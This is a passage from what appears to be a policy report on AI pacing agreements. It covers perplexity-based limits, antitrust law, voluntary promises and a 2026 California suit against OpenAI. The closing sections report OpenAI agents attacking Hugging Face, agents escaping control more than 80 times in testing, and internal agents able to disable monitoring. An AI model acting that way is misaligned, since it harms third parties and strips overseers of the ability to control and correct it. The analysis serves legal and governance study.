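A more serious weakness is that the measure covers only pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself noted that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although its products improved enormously. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall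 (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). A perplexity limit might therefore only halve the pace of progress, and perhaps slow it less than that, because developers would move their effort to methods the limit does not cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' own models.

Companies could also cheat on the test. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agreed that this is easy on a known set of text, but thought most other measures would be easier to manipulate. An assessor could make cheating harder by choosing new text after the company has finished the model.

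Other measures of pace also have problems. METR investigated AI research inside Anthropic and found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if unreleased models are included, and that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress, because the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

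Outsiders can therefore use OpenAI's data to detect that pretraining is speeding up, but not to verify that a company is keeping to a limit. To verify that, an assessor would have to run the test on every large base model, including unreleased ones, and would first need the count of chips and chip-hours to check that the company had not left any models out.

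## Legal analysis: competition law and the force of voluntary promises

Developers that adopted these checks would be competitors agreeing to limit what they develop and to police each other. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. Felstead (2026) concluded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that even if verification worked, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

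A lawful agreement can still be unenforceable. Most of the promises AI developers have made are public statements, not contracts, so a company that breaks one may not be liable to its rivals.

### How American law judges agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. In most cases they use the "rule of reason", under which a judge or jury weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

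A joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so an opponent would call it an output restriction. Courts sometimes decline to use the per se rule if they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or if the product could not exist without cooperation (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Supreme Court applied the second exception to college sports in 1984 because teams have to agree on rules before they can play each other, though the sports association still lost under the rule of reason. AI developers can build models without their rivals' help, so their better argument is that no court has judged a pause of this kind.

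The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue, even if the federal agencies disagree. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If customers showed that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the developers would owe them $6 billion, so even a 10 per cent chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $600 million.

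### Safety as a defence

In the leading case on safety, the National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price for contracts, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so it would not consider an argument that competition itself was too dangerous for one profession.

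Holland & Knight, a law firm, also cites a 1990 Supreme Court ruling on lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients and refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held their boycott illegal per se, although better pay might well have improved the defence their clients received.

Some safety arguments could succeed despite these decisions. Customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is, so a common test could help developers compete on safety. This argument supports shared tests and published results, but not a pacing agreement, which is meant to weaken competition over speed. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. The court would then have to distinguish the engineers' case, where a collapsing bridge would also have killed people who were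 not customers.

Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view companies more favourably if they promised to invest jointly in safety research "while independently determining our development timelines" than if they promised to slow down together. This is good legal advice, but companies that follow it have not agreed to limit their pace of development.

### A scheme for coordinated pausing

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

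1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, stops releasing them, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under the supervision of a third party.
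5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which other models count as similar to it. They describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead has assessed the legal risk of each.

| Version | What binds developers | Who checks | Risk under the Sherman Act |
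|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers | High, with a real chance of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Moderate; easier to defend, but still a restraint |
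| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | None for a pause that the law requires |

Alaga and Schuett preferred the mutual auditor to the first two versions. They expected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but said they were not experts. Felstead is less optimistic, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. American courts can also find that competitors had an agreement even if they never dealt with each other directly. The Supreme Court did so in 1939, after several film distributors had each accepted a cinema chain's terms knowing that the chain had made the others the same offer.

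An auditor still improves the legal position if it applies fixed tests and decides when work can resume. Otherwise, the developers in a pausing agreement would decide this together, which amounts to competitors agreeing on when to start competing again. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a company that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. An auditor that chooses the tests can prevent this more easily than the developers can.

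### Good enforcement is good evidence

Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause work also help prove that it is an agreement, which a plaintiff under Section 1 has to show. A pause with notification duties, inspections and penalties for cheating would provide that proof in writing.

Enforcement can even be the main offence, as in the Sugar Institute case. The Supreme Court ruled against the sugar refiners in 1936 because of the steps they took to make each other stick to prices they had announced in advance. It did not object to the advance announcements themselves.

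Developers could lower this risk by keeping their commitments vague and letting each company decide for itself when to slow down. But then nobody could tell an innocent departure from cheating, because it would be unclear what anyone had promised.

A company that wants to leave a pacing agreement can also use legal uncertainty as an excuse, saying that its lawyers now consider the agreement too risky. Rivals could not easily check this claim, because legal advice is confidential and the risk is real. The parties could agree in advance that a company withdrawing for legal reasons must give notice and let an assessor confirm that it stays within the limit until the notice period ends.

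### Explaining a departure without revealing secrets

Exchanging information can break competition law even if the companies never agree to limit output. Courts usually apply the rule of reason and ask whether the information would help competitors coordinate. Plans for prices and release dates are the riskiest to share, while a general method for testing models is much safer. Felstead adds that access to a rival's unreleased model may be a problem if it reveals what the rival is about to sell.

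A developer's believable explanation for departing from a commitment would include some of the riskiest information to share, because a rival could use the date, size and results of a training run to choose its own launch date.

American agencies addressed a similar problem in their 1996 guidance on health care, which they withdrew in 2023. It allowed hospitals to compare prices and wages through a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the data. Each of these protections would make a pacing agreement harder to verify.

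| Protection | How it reduces the legal risk | What it costs the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral third party holds the data | Rivals do not see each other's plans | They have to trust the third party's judgment |
| Combined figures | Nobody can identify one company's plans | Nobody can identify the company that cheated |
| Delay | Old data say little about the next product | A cheat has longer to gain before anyone responds |

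Suppose five developers each agree to use at most 100 units of computing a year, and a trade association reports that together they used 430. That total is below the combined limit of 500, but one company could have used 130 and the others 75 each.

A neutral assessor avoids most of these problems if it promptly sends rivals a verdict on each company and keeps the evidence to itself. The verdict could also report departures, for example that a company exceeded the limit by accident and will give up a month of computing. This addresses the concern about exchanging information, but the limit itself may still be an illegal restriction of output.

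### Ways to make a pacing agreement safer

The White House Accord brings the signatories together with the government's approval, which is politically useful but gives them little legal protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that informal approval could not make the scheme legal, because Congress had laid down a specific procedure for granting immunity. Amodei recognises the problem in his essay, which, according to Holland & Knight, mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" as ways to make coordination possible.

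The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and if the venture notifies the agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example, the developers would owe $2 billion instead of $6 billion. Felstead thinks the Act probably covers joint work on safety tests. However, it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so limits on releases could fall outside it. It also excludes most restrictions on a member's other research, so limits on training could fall outside it too. Felstead proposes an amendment for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to narrowly defined dangers.

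Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The companies have to describe the arrangement in detail, which would force them to settle ambiguous wording early. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but it would not stop a state or a customer from suing, and a later administration could take a different position.

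General guidance has the same limits. In 2000 the two federal agencies published guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines presumed a collaboration lawful if its members had at most 20 per cent of the market. They also presumed joint research lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A pacing agreement could hardly have met either condition, because it works only if nearly all the leading developers join.

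By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. He would like new guidelines to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause.

Congress could give firmer protection. In 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, for companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would protect a channel for companies to explain departures from their promises, but it is less clear that a promise to stop training would count as "assistance".

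The Defense Production Act of 1950 might offer another route. Section 708 allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies in response to a threat to national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020. But Congress meant it mainly to increase the supply of essential goods, so using it to slow an industry down would stretch the law considerably.

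### European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty is in one way less favourable to pacing than the Sherman Act, because it expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". The European Commission enforced this part of the ban in 2021 by fining Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. The companies had agreed with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. A company in an illegal pacing agreement could also report its partners to escape a fine, so each could threaten to report the others.

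In another way European law is more flexible, because Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that is unnecessary for achieving the benefit.
- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

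In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let most of Europe's washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to society of lower pollution as well as the savings for buyers. AI developers could similarly argue that AI users benefit from avoiding a disaster.

A mild agreement would meet the other conditions more easily than a full pause. A limit that applied only to the most dangerous kind of training, and ended when safeguards were ready, would be easier to defend as necessary. Companies could also keep competing on price, speed and reliability while the limit was in force, as the washing machine makers did. A halt to all new models would leave them much less to compete on. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance.

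### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

Felstead doubts that existing law forbids most safety cooperation. He thinks companies can probably test each other's models, share incident reports and build models jointly for safety research. Antitrust investigations are expensive, and agencies rarely open them into projects that seem to benefit the public. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without waiting for an exemption. Clear guidance may be enough for this kind of cooperation, and a company that refuses on antitrust grounds may simply not want to cooperate.

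An exemption from competition law for a binding pause could be open to abuse. In 1969 the US government sued the main American car makers, alleging that they had used their joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the controls and avoid competing over them. The companies settled without admitting this. Safety standards can also keep out rivals. In the 1980s makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire safety association with their own supporters to vote down plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the association's role in writing safety codes did not protect the steel pipe makers from an antitrust suit.

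The design of a pacing agreement affects how well it would protect the leading companies. If all developers may improve their models at the same rate, the leader keeps its lead while the agreement lasts, whereas a common ceiling on capability lets the others catch up. The leader has more to lose from a ceiling, so it may press for a limit on the rate of progress and defend it on safety grounds. New companies could also suffer if an agreement required expensive audits. Felstead acknowledges these risks and wants a narrow exemption that cannot serve as cover for ordinary collusion.

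### Who can enforce a broken promise?

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive. It has often acted against companies that broke their own published privacy policies.

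Safety promises fit this law less well. A claim to test every model before release is either true or false, but a promise to pause in future is deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, or went on repeating it after changing its plans. The promise also has to matter to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot may care whether it is safe to use, but not whether its developer kept to a training limit agreed with rivals.

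California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act avoids some of these problems. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. It also bans materially false statements about compliance, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

Developers could use such a law to give a pacing promise legal force. Each would write the same limit into its own framework, and the state would enforce it. If each company acted alone, there would be no contract between competitors, though identical promises made after joint meetings might still look like an agreement. The main weakness is that California gives companies 30 days to publish a change, so a company could abandon the limit and not tell its rivals for up to a month.

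Investors can sue for securities fraud if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that was important to its value, and they lost money by relying on it. Courts usually dismiss suits based on vague assurances, such as a company's claim to take safety seriously. Shareholders of many American companies can also sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a central safety risk. The board committees that the White House Accord calls for may increase this legal risk, because directors who receive an auditor's critical report can no longer say that they did not know. This gives directors a reason to act on the report, and perhaps also to prefer an auditor who writes mild ones.

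| Legal basis | Who can sue | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | The FTC | No | An order to change, and fines for breaking the order |
| California's frontier AI law | The state attorney general | Only for reasonable misstatements | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Securities fraud | Investors who bought or sold shares | Yes, unless it was reckless | Damages |
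| Federal false advertising law | Competitors who lost business | No | An order to stop, sometimes damages |
| Contract | The parties to it | Usually not | Damages |

These laws were not designed to distinguish innocent departures from cheating in the way a pacing agreement needs. If a company's executives gave a false assurance that they believed was true, the company could lose a deception case but win a securities case. Rivals can use only the last two laws in the table, and false advertising law applies only to commercial promotion, which may not include a safety policy.

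### What a contract could do

A lawful contract would let developers enforce their promises against each other directly. But courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that break competition law, so a company accused of cheating could defend itself by arguing that the whole pause was illegal.

American contract law also limits penalties. A contract can fix the compensation for a breach in advance, but a court will not enforce a sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. In the two-laboratory example with separate alarms, a laboratory that cheats for one quarter causes the other a loss of 3 units, but the fine has to be about 4.4 to deter cheating because the monitor sometimes misses it. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a fine large enough to deter cheating. If the detection rate rose from 0.60 to 0.90, a fine of 2.8 would be enough, and a court would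 be more likely to enforce it because it is less than the loss.

Courts allow more generous estimates of damages when losses are hard to calculate, as they would be after a broken pause. English law is also more tolerant of penalties that protect a legitimate interest. The contract could instead reduce the violator's future computing allowance, although a court might be reluctant to order a company to stop training. Alaga and Schuett point out that in many countries it is hard to force a party to perform a contract, so a developer could decide to keep training and pay damages.

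OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors show that companies will sign safety contracts with third parties. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. But a rival that is not a party to such a contract normally cannot enforce it. Developers could give each other the right to enforce their contracts with a shared assessor, but this would make the arrangement look more like an agreement between competitors.

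### The federal investigation

The incidents of 2026 have led officials to examine whether AI developers misled the public about safety. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency did not say whether it had found any violation.

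Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, but the details come from an unnamed source. The source said the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, and planned to question senior executives. The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

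### California's suit against OpenAI

California began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The table compares the main allegations in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* with what OpenAI has said.

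| Allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | OpenAI disclosed the attack in July |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The complaint says OpenAI itself gave the state this number |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies | The suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has found |
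| OpenAI resisted the investigation and supplied mostly public or redacted material | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general |

The attack is not in dispute, but the state still has to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted after the filing that no court had ruled on either claim, and that the 80 cases are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

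The allegation about internal policies matters most for voluntary promises. California argues that a company deceives the public if it says it works under strict controls and then ignores them. A ruling for the state could therefore give some legal force to safety policies that no statute requires. It would help less with pacing, because the nuisance claim depends on danger to the public, and a training run that secretly exceeded an agreed limit might harm only the company's rivals.

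The size of any penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes in how the company operates, which could matter more than the fine.

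The suit may also affect how openly developers explain departures from their commitments. The complaint relies partly on what OpenAI told the state. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that admits a breach knows that plaintiffs will read the admission. That legal risk makes voluntary admissions more credible but also rarer.

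American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots who unintentionally break a rule report it to a confidential system run by NASA. Those who report within ten days usually avoid a fine or suspension. Deliberate violations, crimes and aircraft accidents do not qualify. Lawmakers could offer AI developers similar protection for prompt reports to an embedded assessor. Without it, a company's lawyers may advise it to put as little as possible in writing, and the assessor would lose the records it needs to tell a mistake from cheating.
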